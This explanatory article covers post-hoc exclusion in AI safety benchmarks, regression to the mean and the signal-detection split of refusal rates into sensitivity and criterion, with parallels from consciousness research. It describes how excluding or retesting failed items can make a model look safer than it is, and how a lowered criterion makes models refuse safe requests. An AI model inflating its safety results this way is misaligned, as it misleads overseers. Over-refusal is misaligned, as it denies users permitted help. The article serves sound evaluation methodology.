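# Post-hoc exclusion of items and runs in AI safety benchmarks: false sensitivity and regression to the mean

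## Items, runs and the two quantities a safety score mixes

Developers and outside evaluators measure an AI model's safety by giving it a set of test prompts and counting how often it misbehaves. In post-hoc exclusion, they leave some of those prompts, or some of the model's attempts at them, out of the count, using a rule they chose or applied after they knew the results. They often have a good reason, such as a badly worded prompt or a software crash, but the exclusion alone can change the result.

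Suppose a team tests a model on 1,000 harmful requests, one attempt each, and the model complies with 120 of them, a failure rate of 12%. The team reads those 120 answers, decides that 40 of the requests were so ambiguous that complying was reasonable, drops the 40, and reports 80 failures out of 960, or 8.3%. Each of the 40 decisions may be right. But the team didn't reread the 880 requests that the model refused, and some of those were probably ambiguous too. If ambiguity is as common there (one in three), the same rule would remove about 293 more requests and leave 80 failures out of about 667, which is 12% again. In that case, the drop to 8.3% came entirely from reviewing only the requests the model complied with.

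### True rates and observed rates

An item is one test prompt or task. A run is one attempt by a model at one item, with its transcript and score. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model can refuse a request on one run and grant it on the next. Each item therefore has a true rate for a given model, which is the share of runs that would show the behaviour if the number of runs were unlimited. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) defines an item's score this way, as the average over infinitely many repetitions. In practice, evaluators have only an observed rate, the share among the runs they made. With one run per item, the observed rate is 0 or 1 whatever the true rate is. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) uses 40 runs for each model and item, which still leaves a standard error of about 8 percentage points on an item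 whose true rate is 50%.

On safety prompts, the gap exists but varies between requests. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters 876 harmful requests, 20 times each, varying the random seed and the temperature (the setting that controls how random the output is). Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests got more than one verdict among "refuse", "partial" and "comply". For Llama 3.1 8B, a single run matched the verdict from all the samples 92.5% of the time. Some of this variation came from the judge model that labelled the answers, and the models tested were small. More than half of the requests got the same label from Llama on all 20 runs, but 89% of the 112 copyright requests were unstable. A rule that drops items based on their results will therefore catch the stable failures every time, but the borderline ones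 only when they happen to fail. Those chance failures do not reliably repeat on a second run, which causes regression to the mean, the tendency of cases picked for an extreme noisy score to score closer to the average when measured again.

A true rate also depends on settings such as temperature. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) treats each run as a random trial whose chance of failure depends on the model, the prompt and the temperature. It found that failures rose from about 5.5% of runs at temperature 0 to about 7.6% at temperature 1.

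*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) splits the variance of a score into variation in the model's answers to the same question and variation due to which questions are on the test. Averaging over more runs reduces only the first. Ten runs of a 30-question mathematics test, for example, give 300 scores but still cover only 30 questions. Dropping a run therefore affects the estimate of one item's true rate, while dropping an item changes the set of questions being averaged.

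### Which exclusions select on the outcome

What matters most about an exclusion is whether the evaluators fixed the rule before they saw results, and whether the rule depends on the outcome they are measuring or anything correlated with it. All four combinations occur, though people tend to treat the two distinctions as one.

*Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (2026) is a protocol for comparing how much text models use to reason in different languages. It fixes its exclusion rule in advance and keeps the rule blind to the outcome. Researchers may drop a whole record only if it is a duplicate, or if a transport or host failure occurred before the prompt's content could have any effect. Timeouts, crashes, malformed answers and truncated answers stay in as outcomes. If hard tasks time out more often than easy ones, dropping timeouts as technical faults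 would remove failures from the data.

Excluding runs after seeing their results can be harmless. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) reports discarding 100 calls to a model after seeing the responses. A setting had never reached the server, so every response hit the length limit and none gave a valid reading. Because the fault affected all 100 calls alike, discarding them could not favour good results over bad ones.

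The team with the 1,000 requests made both mistakes, choosing its rule late and applying it only to failures. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) describes how this can happen without any intent to deceive. When a criterion gives an inconvenient result, evaluators relax it until the result suits them. Most criteria for language models are written in ordinary prose, so they are easy to reword. The researchers locked their prompts, pass criteria and judging scripts before the first run so that any later change would leave a trace.

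Locking the rule does not settle the matter, however, because a rule fixed in advance can still select on the outcome. The clearest demonstration concerns chain-of-thought faithfulness, which is the question of whether the reasoning a model writes out reflects how it reached its answer. One test edits a step of the reasoning and checks whether the answer changes as it should. Some researchers score only the items that the model answered correctly in the first place, a rule anyone could write down beforehand. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, work out what the rule does to the score. Let A be 1 if the answer changes properly after the edit and 0 if not, and let C be 1 if the original answer was correct. The average of A over correct items is E[AC]/E[C]. Subtract the average of A over all items, E[A], and the difference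 is

Δ = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1).

This follows from algebra and needs no assumption about how models reason. The gap is zero only when correctness and the measured behaviour are uncorrelated. Pan and Pan found a positive gap in all four model deployments they tested on arithmetic problems. For GLM-5.3, on 1,000 items, the correct-only score overestimated the score for all items by 7.4 percentage points. Part of the reason is that models are less likely to answer correctly, and less likely to respond properly to the edit, when a problem has many operations, so keeping only the correct items favours easier problems. A correct-only score is still a fair measure of behaviour on the items a model answered correctly, provided evaluators label it that way.

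The same identity covers any exclusion, with A as "the model failed" and C as "the evaluators kept this item". In the opening case, the failure rate over all items is 0.12, the share of items kept is 0.96, and the share both failed and kept is 0.08. The covariance is 0.08 − 0.12 × 0.96 = −0.0352, and dividing by 0.96 gives −3.7 percentage points, which is the drop from 12% to 8.3%. The formula doesn't depend on when the rule was set, though fixing a rule early does prevent evaluators from trying several and keeping the most flattering one.

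An exclusion rule selects on the outcome whenever the two are correlated, even if the rule doesn't mention the outcome. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) drops any response that a judge model scores at 50 or below for coherence, then computes the rate of misaligned answers among the rest. This filter selects on misalignment if incoherent answers are misaligned more or less often than coherent ones. Rules for building a benchmark can select on the outcome more explicitly. The hard subset of *OR-Bench* (2024), a test of whether models refuse harmless requests, consists of safe prompts that at least three large models had rejected.

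Comparing two models is also harder because the same exclusion rule can keep different items for each. A common score on tests of social bias is the share of answered items on which the model chose the stereotype. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) points out that if training changes which items a model answers, this share is computed over different questions before and after training. Removing answers in pairs partly fixes the problem. When the judge gives no verdict on an answer, *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) also removes the answer to the same request from the comparison condition, at least when computing the shift between the two conditions.

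Sometimes the exclusions are too few to matter. In *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planned 39,165 runs to see when models break the rules of a task, and left out 88. The most affected task lost 58 of its 5,985 runs. Even if all 58 had been violations, the overall violation rate for that task would have changed by less than one percentage point, though the rate for a single model in a single scenario could have changed more if the lost runs were concentrated there. In their record-keeping task, refusals stay in the denominator but count as neither violations nor faithful completions.

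### Sensitivity and criterion

A refusal rate is ambiguous even when no items or runs are excluded. A model that refuses 98% of unsafe requests may be good at spotting them, or it may refuse nearly everything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for yes-or-no decisions based on noisy evidence, separates the ability to spot unsafe requests from the general tendency to refuse. It assumes that each request produces some evidence of harm, that unsafe requests produce more on average than safe ones, and that the model refuses whenever the evidence passes a threshold.

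Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, apply this to refusals. An unsafe request that the model refuses is a hit, and a safe request that it refuses is a false alarm. Let H be the hit rate and FA the false-alarm rate. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)].

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) explains that sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the evidence distributions for unsafe and safe requests, in units of their spread. The criterion, c, is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between them. The higher c is, the more evidence a model needs before it refuses, so a model with a low or negative c refuses readily.

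The function z takes a proportion and gives the point on a standard normal curve, in standard deviations from the mean, that has that proportion of the curve below it. So z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The hit rate is the proportion of the unsafe distribution above the threshold, so z(H) is the distance from the threshold up to the average unsafe request. Similarly, z(FA) is the distance from the threshold up to the average safe request, and is negative when the threshold is above that average. Subtracting z(FA) from z(H) cancels the threshold and leaves the gap between the two averages.

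Suppose a model faces 600 unsafe and 250 safe requests, and refuses 505 of the unsafe ones (84%) and 40 of the safe ones (16%). Then d′ is about 1 − (−1) = 2 and c is about 0. After the developer changes something, the model refuses 586 of the unsafe requests (98%). Two quite different changes could have caused this increase.

| | Unsafe refused | Safe refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0.0 |
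| Lower criterion only | 98% | 50% | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| Higher sensitivity, lower criterion | 98% | 16% | 3.0 | −0.5 |

The middle row comes from inverting the formulas. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) gives the inverted forms, for a memory task, as Φ(d′/2 − c) for hits and Φ(−d′/2 − c) for false alarms, where Φ is the inverse of z. With d′ held at 2, lowering c by one standard deviation raises the hit rate by 14 points and the false alarm rate by 34 points. Both changed models would score 98% on a benchmark made only of unsafe requests.

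The ROC curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every criterion at a fixed d′. As the criterion for refusing becomes laxer, the model moves along the curve from the bottom left corner, where it refuses nothing, to the top right, where it refuses everything. At a d′ of 2, the curve passes through 64% hits at 5% false alarms, 84% at 16% and 98% at 50%. At a d′ of 0, it is the straight diagonal, because the model refuses safe and unsafe requests equally often. Raising d′ moves the model to a different curve, which bows further towards the top left.

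The formulas assume normal distributions of equal spread, and they break down at rates of 0 or 1, where z is infinite. Gupta and Tanwisuth therefore add 0.5 to each count of refusals and 1 to each total. With that correction, a model that refuses none of 250 safe requests gets a z(FA) of about −2.9, but one that refuses none of 20 gets only about −2.0, so the same refusal rate of zero gives a lower d′ on the smaller set. Their analysis counts only outright refusals, so answering a harmful request with a safe alternative counts as a miss. d′ also depends on which requests are in the test and how hard they are, so excluding items can change d′ even when the model stays the same.

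### Why consciousness research met the problem first

Psychologists who study unconscious perception have faced this kind of exclusion since the earliest days of their field. They want to know whether something a person does not consciously perceive can still affect what the person does, so they need trials or people without awareness, which experimenters cannot fully control. They usually test everyone, take an awareness measure (a report or test used to decide whether the person perceived the stimulus), and then analyse only the trials or people classified as unaware. *Kelley's Paradox and strength skewness in research on unconscious mental processes* calls this post hoc subgroup selection, and gives its aim as making sure that any remaining effect comes from unconscious processing. Shanks (2016), in *Regressive research*, traces it to Peirce and Jastrow, who pressed two weights on a finger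 in turn and found that people could tell which was heavier better than chance even when they rated their confidence at zero. Sidis, another early experimenter, avoided the selection by moving a printed card so far away that his subjects saw only a blur on every trial, and they still named the character better than chance. Few later experiments could avoid it this way, and according to *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts*, critical reviews of the field's methods twice sent it into disrepute for a decade or more. Shanks objects to the selection itself because awareness scores contain error, so the people with the lowest scores include some who were aware but scored low because of that error.

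## Regression to the mean after post-hoc selection

Shanks assumes, as most of psychology does, that every score is a true score plus some error. On an awareness test, the error might come from a lucky guess or a lapse of attention, and it raises a score about as often as it lowers one. Across the whole group the errors roughly cancel, so the average score is close to the average true score. Researchers who select the people with the lowest awareness scores and treat those scores as accurate are assuming that the errors also cancel within that subgroup.

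Someone whose true awareness is slightly above zero joins the "unaware" subgroup only if measurement error lowers their score enough. Negative errors are therefore overrepresented in the subgroup, and its average score is lower than its average true awareness. An effect that depends on awareness can still appear in these people, and researchers will then mistake it for an unconscious effect.

### A simulation with no unconscious process

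Shanks simulated 200 people using a model in which unconscious effects are impossible. Each person has a single quantity, S, which stands for how much the person has picked up about the stimulus. It follows a normal distribution with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and it feeds into both of the person's scores:

X = 100·S + 30·e₁

Y = 0.3·S + e₂

X is the performance score, for example how many milliseconds a hidden hint takes off a response time. Y is the awareness score. The errors e₁ and e₂ are independent, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Zero means chance level on both scales, and a person with S = 0 has a true score of zero on both, so nobody in this model performs well without some awareness. The awareness test is very noisy: error makes up about 92% of the variance in Y.

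The average performance score was about 101. Shanks then kept only the people with an awareness score of zero or less, as an experimenter would. Their average performance was 64, with a 95% confidence interval of 43 to 85. An experimenter who didn't know the model would wrongly report that people with no awareness still showed almost two thirds of the full effect. The equations imply that people selected this way have an average awareness score of about −0.73 but an average true awareness of about +0.21. The pattern disappeared when Shanks removed the error from the awareness score, but remained when he instead removed the error from the performance score.

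He also considers an awareness test that is no better than a coin toss. It would label about half of the people unaware, and they would perform as well as everyone else, which would look like strong evidence of unconscious processing.

### How far scores move back

The size of the movement follows from the correlation between the two scores, r. The best straight line for predicting X from Y passes through both averages and has a slope of r·s(X)/s(Y), where s is the standard deviation. So the predicted X satisfies

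X − mean(X) = r · [s(X)/s(Y)] · [Y − mean(Y)].

Dividing both sides by s(X) turns each score into a distance from its own average, measured in standard deviations. With z(X) and z(Y) for these distances (a different use of z from the one in the formulas for d′ and c), this becomes

z(X) = r·z(Y).

In the simulation, the correlation r was 0.28. The quarter of people with the lowest awareness scores averaged about 1.3 standard deviations below the mean on awareness, so their expected performance under the formula is 0.36 standard deviations below average. The simulated value was 0.34. The weaker the correlation, the closer the selected people are to average on the other score. People selected for low performance would likewise have fairly ordinary awareness scores.

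If X is a second attempt at the same test, r is the test's reliability, which is 1 when scores contain no error and 0 when they contain nothing else. Rothkirch, Shanks and Hesselmann (2022), in *The Pervasive Problem of Post Hoc Data Selection*, give the formula for this case in ordinary scores:

true subgroup mean = group mean − reliability × (group mean − measured subgroup mean).

With a reliability of 0.5, the subgroup's true average is halfway between its measured average and the average of the whole group.

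Shanks checked the prediction on data from one of his earlier experiments. Forty people searched for a letter in cluttered displays, some of which kept repeating, and then had to guess which quarter of a repeated display had contained the letter. Chance was 25%, and 14 people scored at or below it in the first half of the guessing test. If they knew nothing, they should have done equally badly in the second half. Instead, nine improved, two got worse and three stayed the same, for an average gain of 8 percentage points. Practice could explain that gain, but it can't explain why people selected for low scores in the second half had scored about 10 points higher in the first. The reliability of the test was only 0.37.

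### Items selected because a model failed them

The same thing happens to benchmark items. Suppose a model's true unsafe rates across 1,000 items follow a Beta(1, 9) distribution, which has a mean of 10%. Half of the items have a rate below 7.4%, and about 4% have a rate above 30%. Evaluators run each item once and keep the ones on which the model was unsafe.

About 100 items fail, and the failure rate on them is 100% because that is how the evaluators chose them. To find their average true rate, note that an item with true rate p has a probability p of ending up in this set, so the set overrepresents items in proportion to p. The average is

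E[p²] / E[p] = (2/110) / (1/10) = 18.2%.

If the evaluators run the same 100 items again, the model will therefore fail about 18 of them. The 900 items that it passed had a failure rate of 0% at selection, but their average true rate is E[p(1 − p)] / E[1 − p] = 9.1%, so the model will fail about 82 of them on the second run. The total is again about 100 failures out of 1,000. The formula from Rothkirch and colleagues gives the same figures, since the reliability of a single run in this example is 1/11.

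A developer could collect the 100 failed items, retrain the model in a way that has no effect on safety, test it on those items again and report that failures fell by 82%. If an evaluator instead discarded the 100 items as unfair, they would report a failure rate of 0%, even though the model's true rate on the remaining items is 9.1%, only slightly lower than before the exclusion.

A second model tested on the 100 failed items fails 10% of the time if its true failure rates have the same distribution as the first model's but its weak spots are unrelated. The first model fails 18.2% of the time even when the evaluators run it again, so the second looks almost twice as safe, although the two are equally safe over the full benchmark. Running the items again removes the bad luck from the first model's score, but the set still contains more of the first model's weak spots than the second's. If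 the two models' true rates have a correlation of ρ, the second model's expected failure rate on the set is 10% + 8.2%·ρ, so its apparent advantage shrinks as their weaknesses overlap more. Panel filters, which choose items by the failures of several models, create the same problem for every model that was not on the panel.

How much this happens in practice depends on how the true rates are distributed. All four rows below have an average unsafe rate of 10%.

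| True unsafe rates | Reliability of one run | Failed items, run again | Passed items, run again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% on every item | 0 | 10% | 10% |
| Beta(1, 9) | 0.09 | 18.2% | 9.1% |
| Beta(0.1, 0.9): most near 0%, a few near 100% | 0.5 | 55% | 5% |
| 100% on a tenth of items, 0% on the rest | 1 | 100% | 0% |

Beta(1, 9) is probably too pessimistic for at least some models. Larsen's mostly stable Llama verdicts are closer to the third row than to the second, though his copyright requests would regress much further. More runs per item also reduce the regression. Under Beta(1, 9), the reliability of the average of n runs is n/(n + 10), which is 0.5 for ten runs and 0.8 for forty.

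### The rebuilt ImageNet test set

A well-documented case in machine learning involves ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers used for years to compare image classifiers. In 2019, Recht and colleagues built a new test set, ImageNet-v2, following the original procedure as closely as they could, and found that classifiers scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on it. One possible explanation was that the classifiers had become too closely fitted to the old test.

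In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced most of the drop to noisy selection. Recht and colleagues had wanted the new photographs to be as easy to recognise as the originals, so they showed each candidate to about ten people, recorded the share who agreed with its label, and picked candidates whose shares matched those of the originals. But the candidates came from the photo site Flickr and were on average less clear than the originals, which had already passed a quality filter. A Flickr photograph that scored 75% was therefore more likely to have scored that high by chance than an original with the same score. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to flipping a pile of fair coins ten times each and keeping the ones that land heads every time. From those flips alone, the kept coins look identical to coins that always land heads.

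Engstrom and colleagues then showed each photograph to 40 new people. The new set had been slightly clearer than the old one in the original measurements, with average agreement of 73% against 71%, but was now less clear, with 80.7% against 85.2%. Agreement rose for both sets partly because the researchers screened people more carefully, so they also went back to the original data. When they repeated the matching with five people per photograph instead of ten, the drop in accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points, as expected if noise in the selection was causing it.

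After correcting for the bias, they estimated that only 3.6 of the original 11.7 points remained unexplained, with a margin of error of 1.5 points. A second correction, which relied on different assumptions, left 4.6 points. By either estimate, more than half of the classifiers' apparent weakness came from how researchers chose the photographs. The researchers selected photographs by human agreement, not classifier scores, but this still affected the results because classifiers also do worse on unclear photographs.

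### A training gain that a fresh exam did not repeat

In *The Frontier Must Grow*, Schröder (2026) reports a case from November 2026 closer to the worked example. He was training Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to predict what short Lua programs would print. His exam was 889 programs the model had got wrong on all four attempts before training. The untrained model got 12 right when he tested it again. He then trained four copies on 300 other programs, and they got between 92 and 131 right on the exam. All four gains were far too large to be chance by the statistical test he had registered in advance.

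Schröder later drew a fresh exam of 2,340 programs without checking which ones the untrained model could get right. The untrained model got 8.3% right, and after the first round of training the copies averaged 8.7%. The uncertainty interval for the gain ran from −1.6 to 2.3 percentage points. Accuracy fell by 37 points on the programs the untrained model had got right and rose by 3.8 points on the much larger number it had got wrong, so the two changes almost cancelled. The exams disagreed because the original contained hardly any programs that the untrained model got right, so it could show gains but almost no losses. He concludes that the first round's apparent gain was largely due to selection.

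Selection may not account for all of it, though. Scores on programs that the untrained model missed rose by 3.8 points on the fresh exam but by 9 to 13 points on the original. The original exam used 25 types of program and the fresh one used 78, so the training may have helped more with the original types.

Schröder had the model always choose its most likely next word, so its answers didn't vary between runs, and two examinations of the untrained model agreed on every program. The noise came from training. When he trained models again on the same data with a different random seed, average accuracy barely changed, but in one pair the two models disagreed on 144 of the 2,340 programs. Which programs a model gets right is partly an accident of its training, and as Shanks points out, anything that makes the correlation between two measurements imperfect causes regression to the mean. Setting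 the temperature to zero therefore doesn't prevent regression to the mean when a model is compared with its retrained successor on a test made up of the first model's failures.

Two further rounds of training on more programs raised accuracy on the fresh exam to 13.8% and then 16.7%, and the uncertainty intervals for both gains were above zero. Scores on the original exam also improved in those rounds. The original exam was a fairer test by then, because each comparison was between two trained models and the exam had not been built from the failures of either.

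### The argument that the danger is exaggerated

Shanks's paper mainly targeted a 2012 experiment in which Sklar and colleagues reported that people can do arithmetic unconsciously. They showed a sum such as "9 − 3 − 4 =" to one eye and flashed patterns at the other to keep people from noticing the sum. People then read a digit aloud, and were faster when it was the right answer. Sklar's team excluded 25 of the 42 participants for showing signs of awareness, and the remaining 17 read right answers about 15 milliseconds faster on average than wrong ones. Shanks modeled the experiment with a single process behind both awareness and speed, applied the same exclusion rule, and got an effect of 10.9 milliseconds, within the margin of error of the real effect.

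This doesn't rule out unconscious arithmetic, and Shanks says that data consistent with regression to the mean may also be consistent with an unconscious process. *The Challenge of Inferring Unconscious Mental Processes* (Shanks, Malejka and Vadillo, 2021) argues more generally that when an experimenter has only one performance score and one awareness score per person, models with one underlying process and those with two usually fit equally well.

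Sklar, Goldstein and Hassin (2021), in *Regression to the Mean Does Not Explain Away Nonconscious Processing*, accepted that selection can cause regression to the mean but argued that Shanks had overestimated it. They said that including a few aware people in the unaware group cannot inflate the effect if performance doesn't depend on awareness, and will hide part of a real effect if awareness makes performance worse. They also argued that awareness tests, including their own, are often reliable. Finally, they objected to Shanks's proposed check, which compares the selected group's performance with the value predicted by z(X) = r·z(Y) and infers an unconscious effect only if the two clearly differ. In their simulations, the check did not detect unconscious processing even as they added more of it.

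Rothkirch and colleagues replied that researchers measure the selected group's performance correctly and instead underestimate its awareness. In their simulation of 50 people, 18 scored below chance on the awareness test, but 14 of those 18 were truly above chance. The underestimate occurs whether awareness helps performance, harms it or makes no difference, because it depends only on the reliability of the awareness test. They agreed that the problem is negligible when reliability is high, but found that reliability often isn't high. In two sets of visual search experiments, with 470 and 913 participants, reliability was around 0.53 and 0.30. They added that the selected group in another of the arithmetic experiments scored 52% on the awareness test, which was reliably above the chance level of 50% even before any correction.

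On the first point, the two sides are partly talking about different quantities. The average performance of the selected people accurately describes those people. But researchers want to know how truly unaware people perform, and the average overestimates that whenever awareness helps. Rothkirch and colleagues say so in a footnote, though they consider it of little relevance because nobody can tell who is truly unaware. Sklar and his coauthors are therefore right that selection cannot create a false effect if awareness makes no difference to performance. But a correlation near zero isn't enough to show that it makes no difference, because a noisy awareness test would produce one anyway.

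In *Progressing, not regressing*, Yaron, Zeevi and colleagues (2023) tested both positions on other researchers' data. Only 4 of the 18 experiments they analysed had an awareness test with a reliability of at least 0.7, which seems to favour Shanks. But they also point out that if an experiment worked and everyone was unaware, reliability has to be low, because participants' scores differ only through error. Low reliability therefore can't show whether the test was poor or the participants were unaware.

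Their results support Sklar's complaint about the check. In simulations with a real unconscious effect, the check missed it in the vast majority of cases. Yaron and colleagues argue that the check actually detects departures from a straight-line relationship between awareness and performance. That would explain why it succeeded in a demonstration by Rothkirch and colleagues, who had made performance jump sharply once awareness fell below a threshold. Yaron's team also re-examined five published effects. None passed Shanks's check, but two passed the team's own method, which does not assume a straight line. *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts* raises a different objection, based on signal detection theory, which would apply even if researchers could correct for regression perfectly.

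Nobody in this exchange disputes that errors don't average out in a group selected for low scores. It is still unclear how reliable the scores are and whether the relationship is linear, but both questions are easier to answer for AI models than for people. Evaluators can run every item several times under identical conditions and calculate the reliability directly, whereas people remember a test and get better at it. If most items have nearly the same true rate, reliability will be low, which shows that the failed items are no worse than the others.

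The straight-line assumption always holds for items that evaluators have run only once. Each item has either passed or failed, and a straight line fits any two averages exactly, so the formula gives the correct expected rate for each group whatever the distribution of true rates. With several runs per item, the formula is exact if the true rates follow a Beta distribution. Otherwise it is an approximation, which can be poor for the items with the most extreme scores.

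## Why trials picked for low awareness do not have low sensitivity

*Functional dissociations versus post-hoc selection* (Schmidt, Lee and Wolkersdorfer, 2024) argues that picking out the trials with low awareness would be a mistake even if the awareness measure had no error and so could not cause the regression to the mean that Shanks describes. The paper concerns experiments in which people rate how clearly they saw a stimulus on every trial, and researchers then analyse only the trials with the lowest rating. Each rating applies to one trial, but sensitivity (d′) describes whole distributions of trials, so a single trial has no d′, and people can give the lowest rating on some trials of a task in which their d′ is high.

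Schmidt and his coauthors were responding to the guidelines in *Studying unconscious processing* (Stockart, Schreiber and colleagues, 2024). The 32 people who wrote the guidelines, including Shanks, held three meetings and adopted only recommendations that at least two thirds of the group approved.

### What the guidelines recommend

The guidelines ask for two awareness measures. One is objective, such as a forced choice between "square" and "diamond" after a shape appears briefly. The other is a subjective report, preferably on the Perceptual Awareness Scale, which runs from "no experience" through "brief glimpse" and "almost clear" to "clear". *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts*, a later journal version of the objection, reports that 78% of the group voted for this scale and 94% voted for collecting all measures on the same trial.

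Stockart and colleagues explain the second preference in their 2025 published version. If people take the awareness test in a separate session, they may be bored and do badly, which makes them look less aware than they were. They may also pay more attention to the hidden stimulus than they did in the main task, which makes them look more aware. Awareness probably also varies from trial to trial even when the stimulus stays the same, and a separate test can't detect this. Finally, researchers can check people's reports against their choices. If people choose at chance whenever they report no experience, their reports are easier to believe.

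The group would rather hide the stimulus so well that no exclusions are needed, but they doubt this is realistic. Strong masking can leave the brain with nothing to process, and people get better at seeing the stimulus with practice. They think it is more feasible to exclude the aware trials or participants and then test whether misclassification could explain the result. They don't endorse any particular test, because the available ones are new.

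Schmidt and colleagues point out that the group never voted on the exclusion itself. They add that any correction for regression to the mean moves the estimate of awareness away from zero, so the "unaware" trials may no longer qualify as unaware.

### Where the lowest ratings come from

Suppose a person has to say whether a faint shape was a square or a diamond. Each trial produces evidence, with negative values favouring "square" and positive values favouring "diamond". The evidence follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, centred on −d′/2 for squares and +d′/2 for diamonds. With a neutral criterion, the person answers "diamond" whenever the evidence is above zero.

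In the standard model of such tasks, the same evidence determines the rating. Near zero, where the two distributions overlap most, the person has little idea which shape it was and gives a low rating. Far from zero in either direction, the person is confident and gives a high one. At a distance x from the midpoint, the curve for the right answer is e^(d′·x) times as high as the curve for the wrong one, so if squares and diamonds are equally common,

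P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d′·x)).

When x is 0, this is 50% for any d′. Even someone who tells the shapes apart very well is guessing on the few trials that land at the midpoint.

With a d′ of 1, the person is right on 69.1% of all trials. Suppose the researcher keeps only the trials within 0.5 of the midpoint. When the shape is a diamond, the evidence falls between 0 and 0.5 on 19.1% of trials, where the person is right, and between −0.5 and 0 on 15.0%, where the person is wrong. Squares give the same percentages of right and wrong answers, so accuracy among the kept trials is 19.1/34.1, or 56.1%. The usual formula for a neutral criterion, z(accuracy) − z(1 − accuracy), converts this to an apparent d′ of 0.31. If the researcher instead drops those trials and keeps the rest, accuracy is 75.9% and the apparent d′ is 1.41, although the person's ability to tell the shapes apart is the same in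 both cases.

| True d′ | Correct, all trials | Share of trials within 0.5 of the midpoint | Apparent d′, those trials only | Apparent d′, all other trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 38% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 69% | 34% | 0.31 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 84% | 24% | 0.61 | 2.71 |
| 3 | 93% | 14% | 0.91 | 3.88 |

Even at a d′ of 3, about one trial in seven falls in the middle band, and a researcher who looked only at those trials would estimate a d′ below 1. Selection does not bias the estimate when the true d′ is 0, because the two distributions are then identical and accuracy is 50% everywhere on the axis.

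Schmidt and colleagues illustrate this with one of their own experiments. A square or diamond (the prime) appeared briefly before a clearly visible target. People respond faster when the prime matches the target than when it conflicts, and this difference in response time is called the priming effect. On each trial, people responded to the target, then said which shape the prime had been, then rated how visible the prime was. They identified the prime correctly on 59.0% of trials rated 1, 64.3% of those rated 2, 72.2% of those rated 3 and 93.3% of those rated 4.

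Keeping only the trials rated 1, "no experience", gives an estimated d′ of about 0.455, compared with about 0.980 over all ratings, where accuracy was 68.8%. Schmidt and colleagues consider even the lower figure too high to call the prime unconscious. Part of the difference may be real, though, because both figures are averages over several people and four time intervals, and d′ was lower at some intervals than at others. If low ratings were more common when the prime was harder to see, a disproportionate share of the trials rated 1 came from conditions with lower sensitivity.

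Schmidt (2013) made this argument in *Invisible stimuli, implicit thresholds*, before the guidelines were published. He considered someone who answers "not seen" on only 10% of trials. The stimulus is far above the usual detection threshold, but a researcher can still select those trials and look for unconscious effects in them. Schmidt compares this to a drug trial that leaves out the patients the drug killed and concludes that it suits everyone else. The share of "not seen" answers probably also depends on how many other answers are available. If the only choices are "seen" and "not seen", people are likely to use "not seen" more often than they would use the lowest step of a twenty-step scale.

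### A separate d′ for each rating

Applying the same formula to each of the four accuracies in the prime experiment gives d′ values of about 0.46, 0.73, 1.18 and 3.00, which look like four levels of sensitivity. Schmidt and colleagues credit Stein and coauthors with showing in 2016 why this is an error. If one pair of distributions produced all the trials, d′ and the boundaries between the ratings together determine the accuracy in every category. The calculation then always gives too low a d′ for ratings near the midpoint and too high a d′ for ratings in the tails, as in the last two columns of the table.

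Researchers who know about the problem can still make this mistake. King and Dehaene showed people images that blended two numerals in varying proportions and asked which numeral they saw. They plotted the answers against the blend separately for each visibility rating, found steeper curves at high ratings, and concluded that clearly visible stimuli have steeper curves. Schmidt and colleagues reply that sorting the trials by rating would produce those differences even if the same curve described every trial. They note that King and Dehaene had correctly analysed the same problem earlier in their paper.

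Stockart and colleagues mention this criticism in the published guidelines, but still suggest comparing objective performance across ratings. They also interpret good performance at the lowest rating differently. The person may have been too cautious about reporting a faint experience, or unconscious processing may have guided the choice, and Stockart and colleagues think there is currently no definitive way to tell.

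*A theory of working memory without consciousness or sustained activity* describes an experiment in which people had to remember where a target had appeared, with a 5% chance of guessing correctly. They were right on 69.1% of the trials on which they reported seeing something and on 22.4% of the trials they rated as unseen. The researchers called the second result blindsight, but a signal detection model with no unconscious process also predicts better-than-chance accuracy on unseen trials, because the lowest rating covers a range of evidence, not only zero evidence. So 22.4% is compatible with blindsight but doesn't establish it. Phillips, in *Better methods won't achieve consensus in consciousness science*, expects such disputes to continue even if everyone follows the guidelines, because researchers disagree about the theory behind the measures.

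### Dropping trials and dropping participants

Some researchers exclude whole participants who do too well on the forced choice, which distorts a different measure than selecting trials by rating does. Error in a rating puts a trial in the wrong category, but all the categories lie along the same ROC curve. The lowest category then understates how visible its trials were, while the d′ for the condition is unaffected if the researcher computes it from every trial. When a participant's test score contains error, that person's measured d′ is wrong, so a group selected for low scores looks less sensitive than it is, which is the problem Shanks raised.

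A longer awareness test largely solves the problem with participants. Stockart and colleagues cite a reanalysis of 12 experiments in which the objective awareness test had 82 trials on average, compared with 335 for the measure of processing. Someone with a true d′ of 0.3 should get 56% right on a two-choice test. That person has about a one in six chance of scoring 50% or less and being classed as unaware on a test of 82 trials, but almost no chance on a test of 1,000.

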